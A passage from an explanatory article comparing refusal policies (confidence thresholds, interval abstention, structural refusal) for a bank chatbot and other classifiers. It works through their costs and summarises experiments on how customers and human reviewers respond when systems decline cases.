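| 5 | 32.5 | 41.5 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 55 | 43 | 38 |
| 20 | 100 | 46 | 61 |

When the penalty for an error is 20, the threshold version has the same overall penalty as refusing every request. This is partly because the comparison keeps the threshold fixed, whereas a designer following Chow's rule would raise it as the penalty for errors increased.

Using a single penalty for every error is also a simplification. A payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover, which is much worse than an unwanted bank statement. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives each predicted label its own threshold. Its classifier predicts whether a river will be too warm for salmon. The penalty is 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert's review. If the reviewer is always right, the system should refuse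 a "safe" prediction when its chance of error is above 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only above 33%.

### Which policy goes first

In the combination above, a request gets an answer if either policy accepts it, so the order matters because the second policy can't correct a wrong answer from the first. If the threshold went first, it would freeze a card for the customer with the mortgage before the grammar checked the message. *Never the Number* recommends putting the structural check first in this kind of combination.

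But a fallback can bring back errors that the grammar had prevented. With the original threshold of 0.9, it would give the mortgage question and the garbled text the same wrong answers as in the first table. A fallback that required a lower bound of 0.9 from the five networks would refuse both. The bank could also send only some refusals to the fallback. When the grammar finds two readings or an empty gap, the program already has a useful question to ask the user, and a network's prediction would add little. Requests with unknown words are better candidates, though the program, like PRECISE, can't distinguish an unlisted synonym from a new topic.

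A more cautious bank could require both policies to accept a request. The same requests then get answers whichever policy runs first, but the order affects computing time and the reason the customer receives for a refusal. Running the grammar first still makes sense because its reasons are more specific. Neither arrangement stops the message about the stolen card, which every policy accepts.

### What each policy needs and how it fails

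| | Confidence threshold | Interval abstention | Structural refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed in advance | A trained classifier and a labelled sample of typical inputs | Several models, or rules and facts with sound bounds | Request forms, a lexicon and someone who knows the data |
| Who sets coverage | The operator, by moving one number | Mostly the designer, through the choice of models, rules and cut-offs | The people who write the forms and synonyms |
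| Errors that remain | Confident mistakes, including on unfamiliar inputs | Mistakes that all the models share, and false rules | Misreadings that fit a form, faulty forms and outdated data |
| Under shift | Errors can rise while coverage hardly changes | Refusals rise only if the bounds widen | New wording lowers coverage, but new meanings for known words cause errors |
| Maintenance | Fresh labelled answers to check and reset the threshold | Retraining several models, or correcting rules and bounds | New forms and synonyms, and updates when the database changes |

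Yu and colleagues tested another response to shift, a gate that refuses any input too far from the training data. They trained a classifier at one place on the Columbia River and applied it to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A confidence threshold sent only 8% to 36% of days to a reviewer and was never the cheapest policy. The gate sent every day at every station to the reviewer, which was cheapest at eight of the ten, assuming the reviewer made no mistakes. Refusing every input avoids the classifier's errors, but the bank would be paying for a classifier it doesn't use.

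### What customers do after a failure

The calculations so far give every refusal a fixed penalty of 1, but the actual harm depends on what happens next. Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *A Conversation Analysis of Non-Progress and Coping Strategies*, studied three months of messages from 1,685 users of a Taiwanese bank's chatbot in 2017. When the chatbot failed, it either asked the customer to rephrase or acted on a wrong reading. Customers reworded their request after 35% of failures and changed the subject or left after the other 65%. In all, 17.6% of failures led them to stay away from the chatbot for more than ten days, and 45% of these absences followed a single failure.

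For ordinary requests, customers reacted similarly whether the chatbot misread them or admitted that it didn't understand. But when they had added an explanation to an earlier message, more than half stayed away after such an admission, about twice the share that stayed away after a misreading. These cases were rare, only a few dozen in all, but they are a reason not to assume that customers will always take a refusal better than a mistake.

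The chatbot failed 25% of the time when customers typed their own words and 0.4% of the time when they pressed a button. Some of that gap must come from buttons covering simpler steps, but it still suggests that a refusal that offers two readings may work better than one that asks the customer to try again.

### What staff do with declined cases

Many systems send refusals to a person. In several experiments, people performed worse in this role than they did without the system, contrary to what designers often assume.

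In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) showed 198 people photographs from automatic wildlife cameras that an AI system had declined to judge, and asked whether each contained an animal. The researchers varied what they told people about the AI's refusal.

With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. When they learned only that the system had declined, this rose to 61.9%, perhaps because they expected a hard image and looked more carefully. Showing them the system's guess lowered accuracy overall. On images where the guess was wrong, people who saw only the guess were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. A bank should therefore think twice before passing a rejected label on to its clerks. (Customers are in a different position, because they know what they meant.)

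In a medical experiment, telling clinicians "the model defers to you" did harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing problems that could have up to three causes. An AI system scored each cause. For one group, the researchers replaced the scores they knew to be misleading with that message.

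| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Misleading scores | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the misleading scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the refusal as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They could also still see the system's scores for the other causes, which may have distracted them. The 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool at work missed treatments 13 percentage points more often than without AI, compared with 2 points for the 78 who had used one. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and training.

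Which cases a policy declines can also matter. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that confidence thresholds decline cases from rare classes far more often than cases from common ones. On chest X-rays, a softmax threshold with 90% coverage declined 48% of the images in the rarer class.

In a further experiment, 226 people sorted images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth ones. They recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. The same thing happened in reverse when most images were non-smooth. People may have expected a more even mix and started to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. The evidence for this explanation is tentative, but warning staff that most cases may be of one kind would take little effort. At the bank, for example, a clerk might get forty mortgage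 questions in a row because the grammar has no form for them.

A refusal can affect how people use the system's later answers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight financial decisions. One group got advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" instead at two randomly chosen points. The advice was always sound.

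When the system had sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves financially skilled followed its advice on the last two decisions 53.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% when it had never done so. They also found the tasks less tiring. Everyone else followed the advice slightly less often after refusals (68.1% against 73.4%), but that difference could be due to chance. Some refusals may therefore be worthwhile when the users are confident professionals.

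### How this changes the cost of a refusal

Yu and colleagues include human mistakes in the cost of a refusal. In simplified form, it is

cost of the review + (chance that the reviewer is wrong) × (cost of an error).

Suppose a clerk's review costs 1 and the clerk gets 5% of declined requests wrong. Each refusal then costs 1 + 0.05c. The threshold version costs 4.5c + 10(1 + 0.05c) = 5c + 10, and the structural version costs 0.3c + 40(1 + 0.05c) = 2.3c + 40. These two now break even at c = 30/2.7, or about 11.1, instead of 7.1. The combination costs 2.3c + 15(1 + 0.05c) = 3.05c + 15.

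| Clerk's error rate | Structural beats threshold if an error costs more than | Combination is cheapest if an error costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7.1 | 2.3 to 12.5 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 2.6 to 33.3 |
| 10% | 25 | more than 2.9 |

If clerks get at least 8% of declined requests wrong, they are no more accurate than the fallback network, so the combination beats the structural version no matter how serious errors are. At 14%, the structural version can't beat the threshold alone either. It avoids 4.2 errors by declining 30 more requests than the threshold version, but clerks would make 4.2 errors on those 30 requests.

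Referring cases to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the classifier on those cases. In the river study, the classifier was right on about 93% of the days it sent for review. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Konuk, Welch and colleagues similarly found that, with ultrasound images, referring more cases to people improved joint performance up to a point and then made it worse.

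This calculation should also account for how a refusal is worded. In the clinicians' experiment, the message was associated with 11 more missed treatments for every 100 needed. If a missed treatment costs 10 times as much as a review, this adds the cost of 1.1 reviews to each refusal for a patient who needs treatment. The bank would therefore have to measure its clerks' error rate on requests that the system has declined, with the message on the screen, because their error rate on ordinary requests could be much lower.
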